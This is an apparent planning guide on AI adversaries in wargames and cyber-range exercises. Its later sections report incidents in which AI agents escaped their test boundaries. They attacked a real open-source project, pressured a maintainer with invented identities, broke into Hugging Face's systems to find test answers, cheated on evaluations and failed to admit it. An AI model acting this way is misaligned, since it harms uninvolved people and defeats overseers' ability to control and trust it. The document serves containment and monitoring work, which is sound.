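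How much AI players escalate seems to depend on the objective, the scoring, the deadline and the model, so these studies don't support a general claim that AI players escalate too much or too little. In Payne's games, each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, so organisers who switch models may change the adversary's character without meaning to. Organisers should record all four settings and test the effect of changing each one.

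### When the adversary is itself an AI

Red Kraken and George Mason's Russia stood in for human decision-makers. In the regional exercise, the attacker is an AI agent, so the model that plays it should be as fast, skilled and persistent as the software a real attacker would use. It doesn't have to imitate a person, so it's no longer a problem if its behaviour seems too logical.

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI attackers that try to spread from machine to machine in a test environment, checking whether each step in a chain of tasks succeeded. It compares agents that worked without an outside plan, agents that first wrote their own plan, and agents that followed an expert's plan.

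In a tabletop exercise, the control team still has to judge each of the model's successes against the adversary specification. The model should also resemble the one the attacker would use. A commercial model may refuse a move or hold back because of its safeguards, while a criminal group could remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. If the specification assumes a downloadable model, the organisers should use one too.

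Imitation becomes important again if the players negotiate with the criminal group, because somebody then has to play a human criminal. It could also affect next year's scenario about the maintenance agent, because so much writing about rogue AI is fiction that a model told to play a rogue AI may play a villain. It is safer to leave out the word "rogue" and give the model only its permissions and its private rule.

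### The objection that technology spoils wargames

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that adding AI and simulation can make a wargame worse. All three work in the Naval War College's War Gaming Department, so they are partly defending their own practice against critics who have accused the college of falling behind on technology.

Their argument is largely about how people behave around machines. People often accept a computer's ruling without questioning it as they could a human umpire's, especially when it comes with detailed charts. The assumptions behind the ruling may be hidden in code, and errors in an enemy's assumed behaviour can build up across thousands of simulated units. Players may also stop thinking about the enemy and start trying to "beat the machine".

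Compton and colleagues mainly criticise software that decides the results of combat, but much of their argument also applies to a model that chooses the enemy's moves. Such a model can respond to actions nobody programmed it to handle, which ordinary simulations often can't. But its assumptions are even harder to inspect, and the George Mason participants complained that they couldn't tell why it acted as it did.

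Learning to beat the machine is a serious problem if the machine represents Russia, because players would be learning ChatGPT's habits rather than Russia's. If the adversary is meant to be an AI agent, learning to beat it is partly the purpose of the exercise. But it is still harmful for players to learn to exploit something that exists only in the prompt, such as a rule that the adversary always demands a ransom once it has captured 25 systems.

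Compton and colleagues say the most valuable part of a wargame is the discussion among the players, which needs little technology. They cite Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that the Naval War College's games between the world wars had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze attacks. His remark is good evidence for simple games, but it also shows that very experienced players missed an unprecedented tactic.

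An AI player might not have done better. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing history. An agent trained on past Chinese operations could similarly repeat them when the situation required something new.

League and Dawson reply to the sceptics that AI players should be compared with human players, not with perfection. This is fair, because human red teams are expensive, vary from day to day and have biases of their own. Organisers can also use both. Panda and Reddie suggest using a model to help people think through how the adversary might respond. In turn 5 of the regional exercise, the model could offer the human red team three moves every two minutes, and the team could pick one or invent another. The players could then question the red team about its choices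 in the debrief.

### Checking an AI player

In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that made its usual choice 85% of the time would do so in all five runs 44% of the time, close to the benchmark's 43%. Over the 15 moves of a half-hour turn, it would make its usual choice every time in only about 9% of runs, so a single run shows one of many games the model might have played.

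Repeating the run measures this variation but can't reveal a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, because weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Finding the bias requires changing the set-up or comparing the model with something else. The control team can do most of this before the exercise:

| Check | Warning sign |
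|---|---|
| Run the same position 20 times | The number of captured systems depends mostly on luck |
| Describe the same facts in other words, and list the permitted moves in a different order | The moves change although the facts have not |
| Give the model the opposite decision by the players | The moves stay the same |
| Take out the reference material | The moves stay the same, so the material adds nothing |
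| Use another company's model | The adversary behaves very differently under the same specification |

Wording can affect a model's choices a good deal. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, one model chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often. They recommend repeating runs, randomizing the order of the options and varying the country. Jensen also co-wrote CSIS's account of Red Kraken, which mentions none of these checks.

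Even if an AI player passes all these checks, it may not resemble the state it represents. The organisers can have a human red team play the same position, strip both records of anything that identifies the players, and ask outside specialists which player acted more like the state and why. Their answers show only which player better fits their idea of that state.

Real events offer a more independent comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. The models' training data may include accounts of those disputes. A crisis that began after a model's training ended would be a better test, although there won't be many such crises.

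In the regional exercise, the control team can compare the model with the human red team from turn 5. Afterwards, it can run the model 20 times against the players' orders from that turn, as it does with the menu of rules. Suppose the red team took 11 systems and the model took between seven and ten, with a median of eight. The model might then be good enough for routine practice, but the red team did better in this test than the model did in any run. The comparison is imperfect because the players gave some of their orders in response to moves the model might not have made. The records of the red team's and the model's moves should still show where the red team found a route that the model missed.

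## Running live-fire exercises against automated attackers

The region's two-alarm rule assumes that monitoring software reports each intrusion as soon as a system is compromised. A live-fire exercise tests that assumption with a real attack on a cyber range, where the alarm may come after one minute, after 40 minutes, or not at all.

Carrying out an order on a range also takes real time. An engineer ordered to disconnect the dosing system has to find the right machine, and if her password has expired, she has to call someone who can reset it. She may also unplug the healthy server beside the captured one, a mistake that never happens in a discussion exercise. Pihelgas, who has defended in several of NATO's Locked Shields exercises, lists avoiding self-inflicted outages among the skills that teams build by returning each year.

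Most of the region's 24 players are managers, and they would have little to do on a range. They can stay at their usual work and answer the phone when a technician needs a decision, which also shows how long it takes to reach them.

### Building the range

Copying all 40 systems would cost too much for a first attempt. Suppose the region copies 12, three each from the government, the power company, the water company and one hospital. The copies might need about 60 machines, nearly all of them virtual. A virtual machine is a computer that runs as software on a larger one, and cloud companies can supply them in large numbers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), reports that it hosted more than half of the virtual machines at Locked Shields 2026 and set up more than 50 accounts for the 16 teams.

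The copies should include the originals' old passwords, missing updates and forgotten connections, since a tidy copy is harder to attack than the real network. Organisers should replace patient records and other private data with invented data. At the water company, the copied controller should drive a simulated pump, so engineers see the tank drain when the pump stops. An engineer from each organisation then lists where its copy differs from the original, and the organisers keep the lists for the debrief.

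On a range without users, every login belongs to the attacker, so any team can spot it. Simulated users, usually programs that log in, open attachments and print documents, hide the attack in ordinary traffic. They also send complaints when a service stops, which shows the defenders how a shutdown disrupts work. Their habits have to vary, because if every nurse logs in at exactly 08:00 and none ever mistypes a password, the defenders soon learn that whoever mistypes one is the intruder. A few people can play staff by telephone and make requests that programs simulate badly, such as a doctor's demand to have the records back at once.

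A scoring program checks every minute whether each service works. It should do what a user would do, such as request a laboratory result, because a server can answer a simple test while returning nothing useful. The score also has to count all time out of service, whatever the cause. If a two-hour exercise is scored only on how many systems the attacker captures, a team that unplugs all 12 of its systems after five minutes gets a perfect score, even though the region loses a combined 23 hours of service. That team beats one that stays connected and loses four systems for an hour each, a total of only four hours.

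*BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an automated defence tested on live office and industrial networks, offers a fuller measure. It combines how far the attacker got, which objectives it reached and how much harm the defence itself did, weighted by what matters most to the organisation. For the region, an hour without emergency call routing might count as much as ten hours without the outage map.

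The attacker needs its own machines, with many addresses, outside the copied network. According to AWS, the red team at Locked Shields disguised its control traffic by routing it through more than 100 deployments of an Amazon service that normally delivers web pages. Pihelgas says that blocking addresses works less well than it used to because attackers can rebuild their infrastructure in minutes. If the region's automated attacker had a single address, the defenders could win by blocking it and would learn a tactic that fails against a real intruder.

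Organisers log what the attacker did, what the defenders saw and did, and whether each service worked. The logs should use one clock and be stored on machines that neither side can reach. Without the attacker's log, nobody can tell whether defenders who reported nothing missed an intrusion or faced none. If the attacker is an AI agent, the log should also include the model's version, prompts and replies. Pihelgas recommends using these records after the exercise to train new staff and improve detection, since they show decisions that defenders made under pressure.

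Between runs, the organisers return every machine to a saved state and clear the attacker's memory of the last run. An automatic check then confirms that all 12 services work. If each run lasts an hour, an eight-hour day has room for six runs with a 20-minute reset, but only three with a two-hour reset.

### How automated attackers choose the next step

What an automated attacker is like to defend against depends largely on how it chooses its next step.

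CALDERA, a free tool from the American research organisation MITRE, has a library of small attack actions. The organisers select some of them, and a program called a planner decides the order. The simplest planner follows the order of the organisers' list, while others group actions by purpose or launch every action currently possible. Some actions cannot run until an earlier one has discovered a fact they need, such as a password. AEGIS also plans, but it searches for a working path before the exercise begins.

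A learned policy is a program trained on many practice attacks to choose actions that tend to work in each situation. Lore, a tool from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, uses logical rules to work out which actions are possible and a trained model to choose among them. Choosing takes very little time, so the speed of the attack depends mostly on how long the actions take.

Training an automated agent takes many attempts, so researchers often do it in simulation. *BlueSTAR* argues that automated defences should be tested on live ranges, and the same applies to automated attackers. In a simulation, an attack on a server either succeeds or fails, while a real server may crash, hang for five minutes or give a misleading reply. A policy trained without such behaviour may stall when it is first run on a live range.

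A language-model agent reads the output of its last command and writes the next one. It needs no library of actions, so it can try things the organisers never listed. But it chooses more slowly than a learned policy because the model has to read and write text at each step.

A designer can combine a language model with a learned policy. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), the language model sets the attacker's goal once every 20 steps, and the policy picks the action at each step. If the model took 20 seconds to respond (an illustrative figure), this would add an average of only one second per action. The researchers tested the arrangement against software defenders in a simulated company network, but not on real machines or against people.

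| | Fixed sequence or planner | Learned policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | As fast as the actions allow, or slower if the organisers add delays | As fast as the actions allow | Seconds to minutes for each choice, but many copies can run at once |
| Variety | Only the actions in its library, in a few orders | The same kind of library, in more orders | Wide, including actions that nobody listed |
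| Repeatability | Nearly exact | Good, if the organisers stop the training and keep the random numbers | Poor, even with the same prompt |
| How defenders come to recognise it | The same actions arrive in the same order | It favours certain moves in certain situations | It reacts to what it finds within seconds, but may keep retrying a failed step |

It is a problem if defenders recognise attacks by the quirks of the attack tool. For example, an attack program might report back to its controller every 60 seconds, and a team that sets an alarm for that interval will catch it in every run. The organisers should vary such intervals and hold back one kind of attacker until the end of the day, so that the defenders have no chance to learn its patterns beforehand.

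One habit of automated attackers worth learning to recognise is their use of valid credentials. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested language-model attackers on commercial, academic and military ranges, and every successful move to another machine relied on such credentials. Alarms that detect only malware would have missed those moves. In *Inside the World’s Largest Live-Fire Cyber Defence Exercise*, Carson (2026) says that attackers in general increasingly log in instead of breaking in. He works for a company that sells account protection, but the range tests support his claim.

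For the regional exercise, a fixed attack sequence suits the runs the organisers want to compare, and a language-model agent suits the last run. The organisers can also let the agent attack an undefended copy of the range the week before, record a successful attack and replay it as a fixed sequence. Every team then faces the same realistic attack, but the replay cannot respond when the defenders close a route.

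### Locked Shields 2026

The largest live-fire exercise, Locked Shields, still relies on a human red team. In April 2026, 16 teams defended the systems of a fictional ally, Berylia, including its power grid, 5G network, satellite control and, for the first time, an election system. They faced about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) by CCDCOE, the NATO cyber defence centre in Estonia that organises the exercise. Teams also had to handle legal questions, forensic work and the press.

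The 8,000 attacks average 500 per team. If play ran for eight hours a day, each team faced a new attack about every two minutes, the same rate as the AI in the regional specification. The comparison is loose, because an attack here may be anything from a defaced web page to a step in a long campaign. But it shows that a large red team can attack at something like a machine's pace. The need for so many people is the main practical reason for a smaller organiser to automate.

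Carson, who had defended in earlier years, observed the exercise. He describes attackers who look for weaknesses, gain wider access and disrupt services so that defenders have to choose between tasks. A team may have to patch a flaw, investigate an alarm, restore a service, collect evidence and brief its leaders at the same time. He thinks teams lose time more often because they are unclear about what is happening and who decides than because they lack tools.

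Little has been published about AI on the attacking side. CCDCOE says its partners helped build AI into key parts of the exercise but does not name those parts. One of its representatives told the defence publisher Janes that language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for both sides, in a form that did not exist a year earlier. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports this as the year's most novel lesson. Neither statement gives the number of AI-driven attacks. Carson lists autonomous attack techniques among the needs of future exercises, which suggests that they were not yet central in 2026.

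More is publicly known about the defenders' AI. Pihelgas belongs to a research team that has tried AI agents at the exercise for years. The agents sort alerts, add background to them and pick out the incidents most likely to stop a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same flaw, and the agent on each machine discovered it separately, at a slightly different time. If the first agent had shared its finding, the others could have acted sooner. An attacker made up of many copies could also act sooner by sharing findings, so the specification should state whether its copies share what they learn.

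Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) makes much bolder claims. It reports that the company's model supported more than 60 analysts at once and helped restore a fully compromised cloud network in 14 minutes, and that forensic tasks took 15 to 30 minutes instead of the two to four hours a senior analyst typically needs. If these figures are right, repairs could keep up with a much faster attacker than the region's three teams can handle. But the figures come from marketing material, and the company compares the forensic times with a senior analyst's typical time, not with a team that did the same tasks without the model.

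According to Kovacs, CCDCOE's director, Tõnis Saar, said the teams were good at detecting and responding to attacks, and that the next task was to turn the lessons into real readiness. That assessment is hard to use in planning another exercise. It would be more useful to know how long each team took to notice an intrusion, and how that time changed when several attacks arrived together.

### AI agents at Crossed Swords

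CCDCOE's smaller exercise, Crossed Swords, trains people to attack as well as defend, and it has moved further toward AI agents. Its AI experiment in 2025 was modest. *Exercise Crossed Swords*, a set of slides by the exercise's directors, Dall and Hladky (2025), describes how planners worked through NATO's planning procedure first without AI and then with freely available models on a small server. With the models, work that would have taken several hours took seconds, although an expert still had to check the results and look for gaps.

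The planners did the work without AI first, so they already knew what to ask when they repeated it with AI, which favoured the AI. The comparison would have been fairer if half of them had started with AI. The experiment also tested planning on paper rather than attacks on a range.

The 2026 exercise ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, with about 250 people from more than 40 countries. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations using Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber models. Suciu's *Учения у границ России* (2026), the Russian version of an article in The National Interest, adds that Daybreak was used at the exercise for the first time and that people kept control of the agents.

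Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes the agents as part of training for offensive operations, and Suciu describes participants with both offensive and defensive tasks. The agents were therefore tools for the trainees. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a human blue team faced an agent as its opponent, and they give no success rates, times or comparison with people working alone. The exercise shows that military operators can build agents within a week-long event, but it doesn't yet show what the agents add to their work.

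### Experiments with human and AI opponents

At CIDeX 2025, human defenders faced AI-planned attacks from AEGIS, though people helped carry them out. Nobody compared how well the teams defended against these attacks with how well they defended against the human-written ones.

In 2025 Justin Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. About 18% of its reports were wrong, and it had trouble with software that needs a mouse and a screen. The scores rewarded finding flaws, so they don't show how hard it would be for a blue team to catch ARTEMIS.

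*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added defenders, but these were AI agents too. Without them, the attacking agents succeeded in 41 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the range. When Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, defended a military intelligence network of 15 machines, the attacker had captured none after 48 minutes. On a company network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. The researchers found that what the defender could see through its monitoring mattered most.

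These results are useful to an organiser even though no person took part. An AI defender can play the region's range overnight, many times, before the staff arrive. If it loses every machine within ten minutes in every run, the monitoring is probably too weak for people to have a chance. If it never loses a machine, the attack may be too easy to be worth the staff's time.

To compare AI and human attackers fairly, an experiment could have each blue team face an AI agent in one session and a human red team in the other, without knowing which was which. Half the teams would face the AI first, so that practice didn't favour either attacker. Both attackers would start with the same access, goal and time limit. With only four or six teams, the experiment could detect large differences at best, but several organisers could use the same design and pool their results.

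### Raising the speed in steps

Organisers should start the attacker at a human pace and then raise its speed and the number of parallel attacks separately. If both rise at once, nobody can tell which one defeated the defenders. The organisers time three stages in each run:

- **Detection** lasts from the first captured system until a member of staff reports an intrusion.
- **Decision** lasts from that report until somebody with authority gives an order.
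- **Repair** lasts from the order until staff have closed the route the attacker was using. Restoring the captured systems takes longer, so the organisers time it separately.

The table gives invented results for the region's 12 systems. The attacker takes its first system at minute 0. The last row applies the times from the second row to an attacker moving at the speed in the specification, and wasn't played as an exercise.

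| Minutes per system | Parallel attacks | Detection (minutes) | Decision (minutes) | Repair (minutes) | Systems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 12 |

The first row is close to the average pace of the criminals CrowdStrike tracked. In the second row, the staff work at the same speed but lose two more systems, because the attacker makes two more moves before they finish.

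In the third row, three simultaneous attacks set off more alarms, so the staff notice sooner. But the decision takes nearly twice as long, because the managers disagree about which organisation to isolate first. Better monitoring would do little for them. They need a written order of priority or authority delegated in advance, and the organisers can then repeat the same run to see whether it helps.

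Each stage can also fail outright. Detection fails if the attacker reaches its goal before anybody reports it. Decision fails if the order arrives after the systems it was meant to save are compromised. Repair fails if the attacker comes back by the same route, or if staff disconnect the wrong machine. The remedy depends on the stage, so a final report is more useful if it identifies which stage failed than if it records only that "we were too slow".

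The six runs might go as follows:

1. One attack at 30 minutes per system.
2. No attack, only the simulated users and a few ordinary faults.
3. One attack at 10 minutes per system.
4. Three attacks at 10 minutes per system.
5. The same again, after the team has changed whatever failed.
6. One attack at two minutes per system, with software carrying out the two-alarm rule.

One run contains no attack, because a team that reports every oddity will look fast in all the others. In that run, the organisers count how many healthy systems the team disconnects. They should also change the attack path between runs while keeping the difficulty about the same, or the staff will remember where the intruder was last time. Even so, some of the improvement in the fifth run will come from practice.

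The last run shows how well the monitoring software detects captures, which participants in the tabletop exercise could not learn by discussing the rule. If the software raises an alarm one minute after each capture, the second alarm comes at minute 3, and the region loses two systems, provided the software disconnects the others within a minute. If the monitoring misses every other capture, the second alarm comes at minute 5 and the region loses three, so the rule still works reasonably well. If the monitoring detects nothing, the region loses all 12.

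### Why full speed can teach nothing

Starting with a slower attacker than the one in the specification teaches teams more, even though the specified speed is the threat the region fears. At the specified two minutes per system, all 12 systems fall within 22 minutes, so a team that needs 25 minutes to stop the attacker and a team that needs 55 would both lose all of them. At ten minutes per system, the first team loses three systems and the second loses six, so both can see the difference their work makes.

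People learn by connecting what they did with what happened next. When everything fails at once, they can't tell whether a password reset was a mistake or just too late, and the attacker may have captured the machines they use to investigate. Some will conclude that the exercise was unfair.

Organisers should also avoid keeping the attack slow, because a team that loses only one system out of 12 in the first run may feel ready. They should keep raising the pace until a stage fails, stop to fix it, and use full speed to test arrangements that don't wait for people. An experienced team may start at a faster pace. The military teams at Locked Shields could probably skip the first step, while a water company with two IT staff may spend a whole day on it.

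### Why range results differ from real defence

A range can make defenders look better than they are. They know that an attack is coming and roughly when, so they watch screens that nobody normally watches at three in the morning. They may also have prepared for months. NCIA, the agency that runs NATO's networks, says in *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) that the three partners began working together in September 2025 for an exercise the following April. Disconnecting a hospital system on a range harms no patients, so staff may order it more readily than they would at work.

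Other features make defenders look worse. Locked Shields teams take over networks they have never seen, whereas a real technician may have run the same one for ten years. SANS, a cybersecurity training company, describes the participants as almost entirely military, and most of them do not normally work with industrial control systems. Janes' source at CCDCOE, however, says they generally come from government and private companies as well. Organisers also include more flaws and attacks than most real networks face, because two days with little happening would waste everyone's time.

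These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different stages. Detection times are probably too short, since everybody is waiting for an alarm. Repair times may be too long because staff are working on an unfamiliar copy, or too short if the copy leaves out the locked server room and the 40-minute drive to the pumping station. Final scores combine all these errors. The organisers can use the list of differences between the copy and the real network to note whether each stage's time is likely to be too short or too long.

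An easy way to check the detection time is to run the attack without warning the staff. The region could leave the range running for a week alongside its real monitoring, with alarms from both going to the staff on duty. The automated attacker would start once, during the staff's ordinary work, at a time only the control team knew. Alarms from the range should carry a hidden mark so that the control team can step in before anybody disconnects a real system by mistake. If detection takes 12 minutes on the exercise day and three hours on an ordinary Thursday, the region should plan for three hours.

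## Keeping an AI attacker inside the exercise

In the last run of the live-fire day, the region lets a language-model agent attack copies of 12 of its systems. The agent is useful because it tries things that nobody listed, but some of them may fall outside the exercise. It could break into the real water company instead of the copy, write to a real employee, or alter the program that keeps the score. A human red team could do the same, but its members know where the exercise ends and what would happen to them if they went beyond it. Organisers can't assume that an agent knows either of these things, so they have to design the boundary as carefully as the attack. Two incidents in July 2026 show how boundaries fail.

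### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It switched off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in all.

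In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and then stopped every run within an hour.

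The agents' instructions were incomplete. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, the prompt listed the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. However, agents sometimes left the test even with correct instructions.

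Mythos 5's own judgement was a poor safeguard too. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation and built 100 scenarios to measure whether a model with a cybersecurity task would attack uninvolved people. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

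An agent that assumes everything it meets is fake is a particular problem for exercises. Nearly everything on a range is fake, so the assumption will hold until the agent reaches something real, which it will also treat as fake.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. The test environment had no direct internet connection, and the agents could install software only through an internal service that fetched it for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test.

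Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's working systems. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used other people's accounts on several outside services.

OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after the internal service failed, they discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI began stopping the test only on 19 July, after another alert.

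Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. That fits AISI's case better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm 11 days before agents reached Hugging Face's service through the rebuilt system, but the people who received the alarm did not understand what it meant and had no rule requiring them to stop.

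Difficult tasks made the behaviour worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An exercise can create the same conditions by accident, because a blue team that closes every route makes the attacker's task impossible. The organisers should therefore give the agent a permitted way to quit, and should end the run themselves when no route remains open.

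### Closing the range

The safest default is a range with no route to the internet. In OpenAI's case the route was a supporting service, so organisers have to treat every machine that can contact the internet on the agent's behalf as a route.

The agent may also need such a connection. A commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so its commands have to reach the range from outside. The organisers can put the program that connects to the model on a separate machine and let it pass commands only to the attacker's machine, or they can run a downloadable model on site, as the AEGIS team did at CIDeX. The region also plans to show range alarms to its real duty staff, which requires another connection. This one should be one-way, sending alarms out of the range.

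A range can also be connected to the internet without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told during an outside partner's test that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one case from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

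A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models in tests run by Irregular. The fictional target's name matched a real website's address, and a model broke into the real site through what appeared to be a basic flaw. The model didn't need an ingenious escape to do this, so the same accident could happen to a region using a weaker model.

Before each run, a technician should try to reach several outside addresses from the attacker's machine and confirm that every attempt fails. The scenario's websites should use a domain ending reserved for testing, such as ".test", which no real organisation can register.

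If the region copies a working password onto the range, an agent that finds it there can use it on the real system. The organisers should copy the weakness, such as one short password shared by three machines, but use a different password. Every account on the range should work only there and expire when the exercise ends.

### Permitted targets and the score

The organisers should write a list of what the agent may attack. For the region, the list contains the 12 copied systems, the simulated users and the few people playing staff. The agent may contact those people only through the range's own telephone and email systems. Everything else is out of bounds, including the scoring program, the logs and the computers that run the range.

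The prompt should include the list, and the network should block everything that isn't on it. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that Australia's cyber security agency published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Prompts do help, though. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate at which models attacked out-of-scope systems by more than 99%.

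By a rough calculation, that isn't enough. If the region rehearses with an agent 20 times, and the agent leaves the exercise as often as Mythos 5 did (nine of 43 runs), at least one breach is almost certain. Reducing that rate a hundredfold still leaves a 4% chance. The rate and the reduction come from different tests, and AISI's agents had open internet access, so the calculation illustrates the scale of the problem but doesn't predict the region's risk.

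The score needs protection even on a perfectly sealed range. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by probing the evaluation software for the answer. The models did not reliably admit this when asked afterwards. In an exercise, an agent might make the scoring program record a capture that never happened, and the defenders would then spend the debrief trying to explain it.

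The scoring program has to contact every system, so it needs accounts that can test a service but not change it. The control team should also confirm each capture using the attacked machine's records, not the agent's report.

### Reading the logs and stopping play

Somebody has to watch the agent while it works. Its log grows faster than a person can read, so software has to pick out the few entries that matter. On a sealed range, the simplest and most useful alarm is one for any attempt to contact the outside, since nothing on the range has a reason to do so. Organisers lose that clear signal if they give the agent internet access.

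A second AI model can look for subtler problems, such as an attempt to reach the scoring program. AISI uses one to find cheating but warns that it may miss cases. AISI also found that models often don't mention cheating in their written reasoning, so the second model should check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

The stopping rule should specify what triggers a stop, who orders it and how it works. OpenAI's new procedure sets a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. An attacker with a two-minute decision cycle could make 30 moves in that hour, so the region should pause before investigating.

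If the exercise runs on virtual machines, the control team can freeze them all at once, so neither side gains time. Two five-minute freezes for false alarms would take ten minutes from a one-hour run, which is much less serious than disconnecting a hospital by mistake. The agent must not be able to access the switch that freezes the machines, and the team should test the switch while the agent is running.

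The person who can stop play should not also be responsible for finishing on time. With 24 managers waiting for the result, an exercise director has a strong reason to put off checking an odd log entry.

### What isolation costs

Real attackers download tools, look up newly published flaws, and hide stolen data in the traffic of ordinary websites. Defenders also depend on outside services, and may be unable to block one without stopping their own staff's work. A sealed range removes all of this. It may also disable security products that send suspicious files to their maker for analysis, which would make the blue team look weaker than it is.

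This loss was AISI's reason for allowing internet access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defended the experiment in Scientific American as reasonable practice, though he thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Organisers have several ways to recover some of the realism:

| Option | What it restores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy tools and reference pages onto the range beforehand | The attacker's usual tools and knowledge of published flaws | Preparation time, and the material goes out of date |
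| Build simulated email, file-sharing and code-hosting services | Attacks and stolen data that pass through outside services | The most work, and the agent may notice that they are fake |
| Let a person approve each outside request | Current information from real sites | A slower attacker, and a person who may approve a harmful request |
| Allow a short list of real sites without approval | Most of the attacker's normal speed | Real people use those sites, as AISI's agents found on GitHub |

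Requiring approval for outside requests can slow the attacker considerably. If each move by the region's attacker needs one outside request and each approval takes a minute, its decision cycle grows from two minutes to three, and it needs 33 minutes instead of 22 to take all 12 systems.

AISI chose tighter controls over complete isolation. It paused its riskiest cyber tests in August, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its work about two months later. OpenAI also introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

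The region has an easier choice than AISI or OpenAI. They wanted to measure the most that a model could do, so any missing tool might lower the result. The region wants to know whether its staff notice an attack and respond in time, so the traffic only has to look as though it leaves the network. Copied tools and a simulated email and file-sharing service should be enough if the simulated users also rely on those services. Blocking them would then disrupt the users' work, as it would in a real workplace.

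### Telling outsiders and handling the findings

Before the exercise starts, the organisers should notify the cloud company that hosts the range, the internet provider, the model's developer and the firms that monitor the nine organisations' real networks. The notice should give the dates, the range's IP addresses and a phone number staffed throughout the exercise, so that a company that sees an attack from one of those addresses can call to have it stopped.

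When the organisers hear of an unexplained attack elsewhere, they should also ask whether they are responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. If an agent reaches a third party, the organisers should follow the example of AISI, which notified GitHub before publishing its account. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted.

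Even an exercise that stays within its boundary produces dangerous documents. Because the range copies real systems, the log of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions for attacking the originals. The organisers should decide before play who will receive each kind of material:

| Material | Who receives it | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|
| Log of a successful attack | Engineers at the organisation concerned | Nothing that would help somebody repeat it |
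| Dependency map | The control team and the nine emergency planners | The general lesson, without places or times |
| Unknown flaw in a commercial product | Its maker and the affected organisations | A description after the maker has issued a fix |
| Confusion over who may disconnect a system | All nine organisations | The finding, once they have agreed on a rule |

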